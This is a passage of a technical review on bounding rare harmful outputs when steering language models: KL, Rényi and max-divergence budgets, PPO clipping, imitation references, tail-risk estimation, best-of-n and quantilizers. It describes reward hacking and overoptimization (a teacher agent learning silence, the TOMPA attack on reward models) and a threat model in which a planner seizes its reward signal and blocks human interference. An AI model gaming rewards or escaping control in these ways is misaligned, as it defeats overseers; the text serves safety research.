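Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter responses from Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for Llama's responses looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens were also light-tailed.

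Random samples of this size contain little information about events rarer than one in 30,000, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored about 2.2, and Llama's probability of producing it was around e^(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A policy that sampled only from the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's responses, ranked by reward, would have the same KL divergence and gain far more.

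These results are consistent with light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues warn that rewards based on real-world outcomes could be heavy-tailed, as trading profits are known to be. A developer could clip such rewards to a fixed range, but a trading agent would then have no incentive to keep losses from growing past the bottom of the range.

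Light-tailed rewards limit how much average reward a policy can gain at low KL, but they don't lower the maximum probability a rare event can reach. In the earlier example, a reward that could only be 0 or 1 was enough to raise a one-in-a-million event to its maximum probability of 9.5%.

### What ratio caps and Rényi limits change

A max-divergence limit of ε prevents the construction, because the average of a nonnegative reward can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. With a limit of one nat, the average error in the first example can rise from 1.5 to at most 4.1 points, and the best policy reaches only 2.1. The probability of outputs with errors above 100 can rise to 2.7 in a million, at which point they contribute about 0.0004 points to the average.

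A Rényi limit of order 2 also bounds the gain in this example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a limit of D nats allows a gain of at most σ√(e^D − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. Here σ is 0.87, so a limit of one nat allows a gain of at most 1.1 points. But if errors exceeded t with probability 1/t^1.5, σ would be infinite and the order-2 limit would no longer bound the gain. A max-divergence limit still would, because the average error would be finite, at 3 points.

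Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best policy under a Rényi constraint of any order α above 1. It gives zero probability to outputs with rewards below some threshold t, and multiplies the probability of the others by an amount proportional to

(r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1))

Suppose one output's reward exceeds the threshold by a million times as much as another's. Under a Rényi constraint, the first output's likelihood ratio is a million times the second's at order 2, 100 times at order 4 and 4.6 times at order 10. Under a max-divergence constraint, the two ratios are equal. Under a KL constraint, an output's likelihood ratio grows exponentially with its reward.

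A Rényi limit of order 2 is therefore much weaker than a worst-case cap. For a one-in-a-million event and a limit of one nat, it lets the probability rise to 0.13%, about 480 times the max-divergence ceiling. To guarantee the same ceiling as one nat of max-divergence, the order-2 limit would have to be about three millionths of a nat. That is only three times the KL limit with the same guarantee, so order 2 offers little advantage over KL to a developer who wants to keep a rare event close to its original probability.

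### Training with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested these penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model they first fine-tuned on dialogues. They then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model as the proxy. A stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, not used in training, scored responses to 128 held-out prompts. They call its score the "gold reward", although it can also be wrong.

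The experiments created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each proxy reward to a power κ of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With κ = 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of outputs stays the same. All the experiments used β = 1, and they compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

With KL and a power above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the gold reward rose at first and then collapsed. With every order from 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then leveled off, and it kept increasing with the proxy reward. Zhang and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

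They repeated the Rényi runs with random heavy-tailed noise added to the reward and again saw no collapse. Those runs used orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so they don't provide a second comparison with KL.

Another experiment used an attack called TOMPA, in which a policy searches for token sequences that a reward model overrates, even if they are nonsense as text. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and its target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a different vocabulary. The attack fed the policy's token IDs directly into the target, without the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts with eight responses each and used a separate reward model to check the decoded text.

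Under KL, the target's reward kept rising while the separate score rose and then fell. Under Rényi divergence of orders 2 and 4, the two scores generally rose together until the separate score leveled off. Order 4 also produced fewer extremely high rewards than order 2. These results are better evidence than those from the power transformation, because the extreme rewards here came from the reward model's own weaknesses.

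But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. For any policy, a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the same β gives a stronger penalty. A larger β might have prevented the collapse under KL as well. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation may also have reduced the effect of the extreme rewards. In a group of four, the size used in the first set of runs, this division keeps any normalized reward below 1.8, however large the original reward was.

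The theory also concerns constraints, whereas the experiments used penalties. With β = 1, the penalty for producing a one-in-a-million output 1% of the time is 0.08 points under KL and 4.6 points under Rényi divergence of order 2. The larger penalty makes it much harder for training to increase the output's probability gradually. But the penalty for producing it every time is 13.8 points at every order, so if its reward is over 13.8 points higher than the others', always producing it still scores better than matching the reference.

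### Why PPO clipping isn't a max-divergence budget

PPO uses likelihood ratios too, but for a different purpose. The training system samples a batch of responses from the current policy, called the rollout policy, and then makes several updates with that batch. For each sampled token, it calculates ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy. It also estimates an advantage A, which is positive if the response scored better than expected. PPO then maximizes the average of

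min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A)

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With a typical c of 0.2, once the ratio for a token with positive advantage passes 1.2, raising it further brings no more reward.

These ratios compare a policy with its latest predecessor, not with the reference. For example, the formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has a clipped ratio to the old policy and a separate KL penalty relative to the reference.

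PPO also checks the probability ratio only for the tokens it samples. If a token has a one-in-a-million probability at every position, a batch of 100,000 tokens will miss it about 90% of the time. Updates for other tokens can still raise its probability, because all tokens share the same model parameters. Even if every token ratio stayed at or below 1.2, the probability of a 1,000-token response could grow by a factor of e^182.

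### The case against ratio limits

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO restricts the wrong changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio ρ is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 0.1% of the probability has moved. If a common token drops from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which PPO allows, although 19% of the probability has moved. They point out that the total variation distance is half the average of |ρ − 1| under the rollout policy, so PPO in effect estimates this distance from a single token.

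Their experiments support this argument. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and removed clipping for tokens with probabilities below 10%, it learned substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit helped little, while removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later fell as the model's outputs lost variety.

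They also investigated why training sometimes collapses. In one test, at most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse. These updates lowered a sampled token's probability by more than 0.5 because the response containing it had scored badly. Blocking them was enough to stabilize training.

DPPO, a replacement for PPO, blocks an update when the estimated divergence between the whole token distributions is too large. The simplest version estimates this divergence from the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO in five larger experiments on mathematics with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. It also reached higher scores when the rewards came from learned models.

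This is good evidence that small ratio limits slow learning, but the experiments measured performance and stability and did not check for rare harmful outputs. If the rare token in the first example begins a command to delete files, its rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 makes the command a hundred times more likely. An absolute threshold of 0.1 would let a token's probability rise from one in a million to about 10%. DPPO's KL version averages under the rollout policy, and this direction of the KL divergence protects rare events least.

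A developer could combine the two approaches by using a DPPO-style rule for each update and a looser cap, such as a hundredfold increase, on each token's probability relative to a fixed reference policy. That cap would still keep a useful token that starts at a probability of 0.00001 from rising above 0.001. Qi and colleagues did not test how much performance depends on such rare tokens.

### Limits on whole sequences

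Training systems usually generate responses with one piece of software and calculate updates with another. The two can give different probabilities even with identical model parameters, and these differences matter more in long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting error in the predicted improvement from an update. For a response of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token, the classical bound is 1,677, which is too large to be useful when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

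They reduce this bound to 8.2 by also using the total KL over the sequence, which they take to be 0.01 nats, and to 4.1 by using total variation distances. The average reward can't change by more than 1, so both new bounds are still very large, although the paper calls them non-vacuous. Both KL divergences would have to be about a tenth as large to reduce the bound of 8.2 to 0.8.

All the bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, and Li and colleagues prove that this can be large even when the average is small. In their counterexample, the policies differ by one nat after a certain sequence of tokens and agree everywhere else. As that sequence becomes rarer, the average KL goes to zero but the maximum stays at one nat.

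PPO doesn't control the maximum either. Suppose the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9 (the paper has these two values reversed). The ratio is 900, but PPO doesn't clip it if the token has a negative advantage, so the update is huge and wrong. Ignoring only that token would leave the rest of the response in the update, although the mismatch makes the whole response unreliable as evidence.

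Trust Region Masking therefore excludes a whole response from the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, PPO clipping made the mismatch worse, while masking kept training stable when it limited the KL divergence to either a maximum of 0.05 nats at any token or an average of 0.001 nats. When these limits were doubled, training was stable only if both were applied together.

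This method takes the largest value over positions in a response, but the value at each position is an average over tokens under the rollout policy, so the method does not cap likelihood ratios. With a threshold of 0.05 nats, a token's probability could rise from one in a million to about 4.9% without the response being excluded.

### KL terms in current training

Recent training recipes differ on whether they keep a KL term. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty as typical when training on a learned reward model. For tasks with checkable answers, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* notes that some recent methods leave it out to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a well-designed KL term improves reasoning and stability.

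The best public evidence from a leading developer comes from DeepSeek, which publishes its training objectives. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term and corrects the way GRPO estimates it. The original estimator assumes that the samples come from the current policy, but they come from an older one. The correction weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. DeepSeek also excludes low-scoring responses when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them, much as Trust Region Masking does.

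*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the KL term because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found, in small experiments that trained models from scratch, that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task. The KL term in these experiments used β = 0.04 and measured divergence from the latest rollout policy, so it stabilized individual updates but didn't limit the total change over training.

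The penalty's effect also depends on its coefficient, which the same paper set to 0.001 when training a language model on school mathematics problems. If the penalty applied to whole outputs and a fixed reference, the penalty for making a one-in-a-million event certain would be only 0.014 points of reward.

Some recipes keep the KL term but update the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy, because training can run for thousands of steps and move far from the starting point. The increases allowed at each stage then compound. With a limit of 0.1 nats per stage, a one-in-a-million event can reach 44% after four stages, compared with 1.2% under a fixed reference with the same 0.1-nat limit.

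## When the reference is wrong or its rare-event probability is unknown

Both budgets limit p only relative to q, so they give little protection if the reference itself makes the event too likely. Developers usually want protection relative to what trusted people would do, but the reference is only a model trained on records of what people did. It may make E much more likely than those people would, and because E is rare, the developer may not know its probability under the reference.

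### What imitation training controls

Let T be the trusted policy, for example a team of careful staff, and let Q be a model that imitates it. Training raises the average of log Q(y) over examples y of what T did. This is the same as lowering KL(T||Q), because the average of log T(y) doesn't depend on Q.

KL(T||Q) is not very sensitive to how often Q does things that T avoids. If the staff never do E, and Q does it 0.1% of the time but does everything else in the same proportions as they do, KL(T||Q) is only 0.001 nats, while KL(Q||T) is infinite. Even a million training examples from T are only e times as likely under a model that gives E probability 0 as under one that gives it probability 0.000001. KL also doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a steered policy close to Q can be very far from T.

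LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured errors of this kind in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could calculate the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language. The new models gave too little probability to new sentences from the language, especially the rarest ones, and too much to ill-formed sentences that the researchers made by altering real ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. These models are small and old by current standards, but some had the same architecture as the model that generated the language, so their task was easier than imitating people.

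### A theorem about simple behavior

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has this problem, however much data it receives. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer can carry out exactly. It assigns every computer program that could be generating the trusted people's actions a starting weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

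A planner then tries to maximize a reward while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that getting near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a situation that has never occurred before, which we can call the trigger. Once it occurs, there is a policy whose expected reward is as close to the maximum as anyone cares to specify, and whose KL divergence from the imitator from then on is at most

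Δ ln 2 nats

Here Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the trigger and a number that sets the target reward, plus a constant for the planning code. (The paper divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still true.)

The proof gives every program in the imitator's mixture a twin. The twin behaves exactly like the original until the trigger occurs and then switches to the planner's policy, π. Writing this switch into a program takes at most Δ extra bits, so each twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. The data can't change this ratio before the trigger, because until then the two have made identical predictions. When the trigger occurs, the twins therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them now follow π. For every sequence of actions y, the imitator's probability Q(y) satisfies

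Q(y) ≥ 2^(−Δ) π(y)

Taking logarithms and averaging under π gives the KL bound.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. As the record grows, some simple triggers stop being unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of step one trillion is unprecedented and takes very few bits to describe. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

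### Whether max-divergence escapes

Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for KL, but the inequality in their proof holds for every sequence of actions, not just on average. The largest log ratio is therefore also at most Δ ln 2, so a max-divergence budget of that size permits the same policy. Neither measure stops a policy from copying the imitator until the trigger and saving its whole lifetime budget for that moment.

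The two budgets do differ when they are smaller than Δ ln 2. The theorem in effect sets a lower bound on q, since the imitator gives the planner's policy a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). If Δ is 1,000 bits, that bound is around 10⁻³⁰¹, and always following the planner would use 693 nats at that weight. A KL budget of one nat would still let a policy follow the planner on about 0.15% of occasions. With one nat of max-divergence, the share could be at most e times the weight the imitator gives the planner. This guarantee is strong if the weight is near the lower bound but weak if it is much higher, and the theorem doesn't determine the actual weight.

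A total variation budget would be worse than a KL or max-divergence budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy with a total variation budget raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward, even if the reference perfectly imitates the trusted people.

### A teacher that stops talking

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an experiment. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, as the reference. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

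They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. A low penalty didn't restrain the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, and with a high penalty it never started to learn. They therefore built the limit into the policy by blending the agent's proposed distribution for each token with Mixtral's. The blend was set to use a chosen share of the KL budget left for the episode. The total budget was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

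With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply has neutral sentiment, which scores 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. Both changes used the budget mostly at the start, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral gives further empty turns a higher probability. With 10 nats, the agent used almost the whole budget making empty replies more likely but couldn't produce them reliably.

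GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

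Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budgets the same, which halved the KL available per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget. A low average KL per token therefore doesn't show that a long output stays close to the reference.

They argue that the fault lies partly in the reference. A budget of 10 nats can make an event certain if the reference gives it a probability of at least one in 22,026. They doubt that even one in 22,000 of the relevant conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged more from the training data than from the model. But they didn't measure this, and web text may contain more broken transcripts than expected.

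The experiment supports the claim that a planner can push an imitator into simple behavior with little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether reward-maximizing plans are themselves simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also limited only KL divergence. Since 20 nats of KL was enough for near-total silence, a max-divergence limit of 20 nats would probably have allowed it too, whereas a limit of one or two nats would not.

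### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models of an office worker are still plausible. One gives "reply" 60% and "forward" 40%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator replies with probability 50%, forwards with probability 40% and asks for help with probability 10%. If either model gave an action zero probability, the imitator would never take it unprompted.

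A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If the true demonstrator is among the models and starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it stays in the set, the imitator's probability for an action never exceeds the demonstrator's.

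That inequality is what ordinary imitation lacks. If N is the cautious imitator and N(y) ≤ T(y) for every output, then P(y)/N(y) is never smaller than P(y)/T(y). Any KL budget measured from N therefore also holds relative to the trusted people, as Cohen and colleagues prove. The same comparison works for max-divergence and gives

P(E) ≤ e^ε N(E) ≤ e^ε T(E)

An act the trusted people would never take stays impossible under either budget. But the remedy doesn't make a KL budget stricter, so an act they take very rarely can still become common.

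The drawback is that the system sometimes can't act, so the planner must be able to stop and call a person. When the imitator's probabilities add up to only 90%, any policy that always acts diverges from it by at least 0.105 nats. When the plausible models disagree completely, no finite limit on the divergence permits any action.

How often the imitator would ask for help depends on the setting. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed help probabilities over an infinite lifetime has a finite expected value. They also simulate a travel agent whose clients quit if the restaurant recommendations they get clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, most of them without a client request. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

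The proven bounds are far weaker than this result. For the travel agency, with equal starting weights, the bound on the total of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although that total can't exceed the number of steps. Another theorem bounds the chance of a bad event when the imitator runs by itself and asks for help as needed. Over a run of this length, that bound is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

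The method's guarantee requires a good choice of α and a set of candidate models that includes the true demonstrator, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Nobody knows how to run a good approximation of the method at the scale of a language model. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives, and some filters use several references in a related way. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

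In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. People can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues partly agree. They expect somewhat better than human performance, and they say that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a more capable system achieves.

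### Estimating q from clean tests

A developer who accepts the reference still needs to estimate q. The simplest method is to sample from the reference and count failures. If a million independent samples contain none, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that q is at most three in a million, because a higher q would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. In general, the limit is about 3/n for n samples without a failure. The table shows what each limit implies for a steered policy with a budget of one nat.

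| Clean samples | Upper limit on q | Ceiling on p, max-divergence | Ceiling on p, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 in a million | 810 in a million | 18% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 8.1 in a million | 10.5% |
| 100 million | 0.03 in a million | 0.081 in a million | 7.3% |

Ten thousand times as much testing lowers the max-divergence ceiling by a factor of ten thousand, but the KL ceiling by a factor of only 2.5. The developer would need about 2 × 10⁴⁶ clean samples to lower the KL ceiling to 1%.

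The max-divergence ceiling is also more sensitive than the KL ceiling to errors in q. If the developer believes q is one in a million but it is actually 100 in a million, the true max-divergence ceiling is 100 times higher than the developer thinks. The KL ceiling rises only from 9.5% to 15.5%, although even 9.5% is too high to be very reassuring.

A developer could skip the reference and test the steered policy directly. A million clean samples from P show that p is at most three in a million, without a divergence budget. But one set of samples from the reference serves for every later policy within the budget. If someone thinks of a new kind of harm, the developer can also search the stored samples for it. Both approaches depend on a judge that recognizes the harm and on test prompts that resemble the ones users will send.

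### Estimating rarer failures

Testing each prompt once badly understates how many prompts can produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small, open, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

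Drawing 10,000 samples per prompt takes a lot of compute, so one method uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. It alters the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, samples from that version, and weights each harmful sample by its likelihood ratio, the original model's probability divided by the unsafe version's. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is one in 10,000. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about that size, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

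The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. There was no direct test to check its estimates of much smaller probabilities. If the original model occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, a few hundred samples will usually not include it, and the estimate will be too low.

Angell and colleagues also found that q can change greatly with the wording of a prompt. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.9 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. With Phi-4 as the reference, a max-divergence limit of one nat would cap a policy's probabilities at about 2.5 in a million and 52%. The cap holds for each prompt, but q measured on one wording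 is a poor guide to q on another.

Developers therefore need to know how q varies over the prompts users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate the highest q in a much larger deployment. They convert each test prompt's q to a score. According to extreme value theory, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In tests on misuse, they used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

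If the estimate of the reference's rare-event probability is off by a factor of ten, the bound that a ratio cap gives on the policy's probability is off by the same factor. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Most of them used the probability of a fixed harmful text or keyword in place of the probability of any harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this substitution.

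*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting how many answers a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. The method sets a lower limit for each prompt, and these limits are correct for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. In tests with about 30 million responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of correct limits stayed close to that target. The guarantee is an average over prompts, so it may fail for the prompts that look safest, and it assumes that the mix of prompts doesn't change. The experiments capped the limits below 2,400 answers per prompt. If answers are independent, a 90% limit of 2,400 corresponds to a q of about 44 in a million, well above one in a million.

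Researchers can check estimates of much rarer events only in models small enough to sample billions of times. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used transformers with one, two and four layers, on which earlier researchers had run about four billion random inputs. They estimated the probability that the model ranks a given token first, for tokens where that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

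Methods that search for inputs leading to the token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones, just as the roughly one-in-a-million event of twenty heads in a row can be broken into single coin flips. Its estimates centered closer to the true probability but varied more, and some were far too low.

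Parulekar and Liu suggest an audit for catastrophic risks may do better with the method that tends to overestimate. The same applies to a ratio cap, because an estimate of zero would imply that the event can't happen at any budget. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) extends such estimates from single tokens to whole completions, including ones orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling can detect. However, according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments mainly measured the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories.

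## Filters and selection rules that enforce a ratio cap

A developer can enforce a ratio cap without training by sampling several outputs and using a fixed rule to choose one for the user. For the simplest rules, the cap depends only on the number of samples or the share of samples that pass, so it holds even if the rule selects bad outputs.

### Resampling and abstaining

Suppose a filter checks each output of the reference policy, and the system resamples until one passes. If a fraction a of the reference's outputs pass, the steered policy is the reference conditional on passing:

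P(y) = Q(y)/a if y passes, and 0 otherwise

If a filter passes a fraction a of outputs, no event can become more than 1/a times as likely among the outputs that pass. A filter that passes 90% of outputs can raise a one-in-a-million event to at most 1.11 in a million, even if it mistakenly passes every harmful output. The KL divergence and the max-divergence both equal log(1/a), which is 0.105 nats for this filter. A filter that passes only one output in a thousand could raise the same event to 0.1%.

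Some filters accept at random, with a probability that depends on the output. The cap is still 1/a, where a is the average acceptance probability.

A filter that abstains after a rejection has a stronger guarantee than one that resamples. Each passing output keeps its original probability, and only abstention becomes more likely. The reference never abstains, so the max-divergence is formally infinite, but the probability ratio is at most 1 for every event that doesn't include abstention. This guarantee no longer holds if users resend the prompt after an abstention, because they are then resampling manually.

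A system can also resample up to R times and then abstain. The probability of a passing output y is then

P(y) = Q(y) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(R−1)]

where each term in the brackets is the probability that all earlier tries failed. The sum can't exceed R or 1/a. With a = 10% and R = 5, it is 4.1, and the system abstains 59% of the time. The limit R is useful because a can vary from prompt to prompt, and a developer who doesn't know it still has a cap of R.

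### Best-of-n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-reward output of n draws, for the case where no two outputs have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. Then

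P(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from Q and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two outputs have the same score, it returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. The first term is the probability that none of the n draws beats y, and the second removes the cases where all of them score below it. The difference factors into F(y) − F⁻(y), which is Q(y), times a sum of n terms that are each at most 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n.

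Best-of-100 sampling can raise an event's probability by at most a factor of 100, so a one-in-a-million event stays below one in ten thousand even if the reward model gives it the highest score. A KL limit of 3.6 nats, theKL divergence of best-of-100, would alone allow a probability of up to 31%.

The 3.6 nats come from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. If each output has a tiny probability and u is the fraction of reference outputs that score below the selected one, the likelihood ratio is n u^(n−1). Over selected outputs, log u averages −1/n, so the average log ratio is about one nat below its maximum of log n.

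Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though researchers had commonly treated it as exact. In their counterexample, the reference has two equally likely outputs, and one has a higher reward. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ = one in a billion, that is about 0.00002 nats, so the formula is usually accurate for long texts.

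Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer version that picks one of the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/β). They find that it reduces the harm from overoptimizing a reward model, especially a poor one. The cap of n still holds, and if the rewards span a range of Δ, a lower cap also applies:

P(y)/Q(y) ≤ n / [1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ/β)]

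With n = 100, a reward range Δ of 1 and β = 0.5, this cap is 6.9. As n grows, the cap approaches e^(Δ/β), the cap for the best policy under a KL penalty. Unlike that policy, soft best-of-n still has a cap of n when rewards are unbounded.

Applying best-of-n to each block of a long output weakens the guarantee, because the caps for the blocks multiply. Beirami and colleagues note that this blockwise method generally reaches a similar tradeoff between reward and KL with about a tenth as many draws. But choosing the best of four drafts for each of ten paragraphs gives a cap of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Suppose E requires a certain feature in every paragraph, and the reference includes it in each paragraph with a probability of about 25%, so that E has a probability of one in a million. If the reward favors that feature, E's probability rises to about 2.3%.

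### Selection bits

The cap of n applies to any rule that returns one of n independent reference outputs, even if an adversary chooses which one, because the returned output must still be among the n draws.

Choosing one of n outputs takes log₂ n bits, so best-of-100 uses about 6.6 bits. Each bit of selection can at most double an event's probability. With 20 bits, or about a million draws, a selector could produce a one-in-a-million event 65% of the time. One bit of KL divergence allows a much larger increase than one bit of selection, because it can raise the same event's probability to 6.8%.

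Discarded draws also count toward the cap. If a service uses best-of-10 and a user generates ten answers and keeps a favorite, the combined cap is 100.

The same accounting works for messages. If a powerful but untrusted model sends a b-bit hint to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer, then whatever the hint, each answer is at most 2^b times as likely as it would be with a random hint. A 10-bit hint allows an increase of about a thousandfold. A hint of ten ordinary words could carry over a hundred bits, which would make the cap too loose to be useful for almost any event of practical interest.

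### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to their base probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility, and her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarized the work in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer makes each action in the top fraction 1/f times as likely and never chooses the others. Its expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution when f is 10%, and at most 100 times when f is 1%.

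Suppose a developer wants a system to make money on the stock market, and the stated goal doesn't mention market crashes. If one in a million of the plans in the base distribution would cause a crash, a top-1% quantilizer causes one with probability at most one in ten thousand. This holds even if crashing the market is the most profitable plan.

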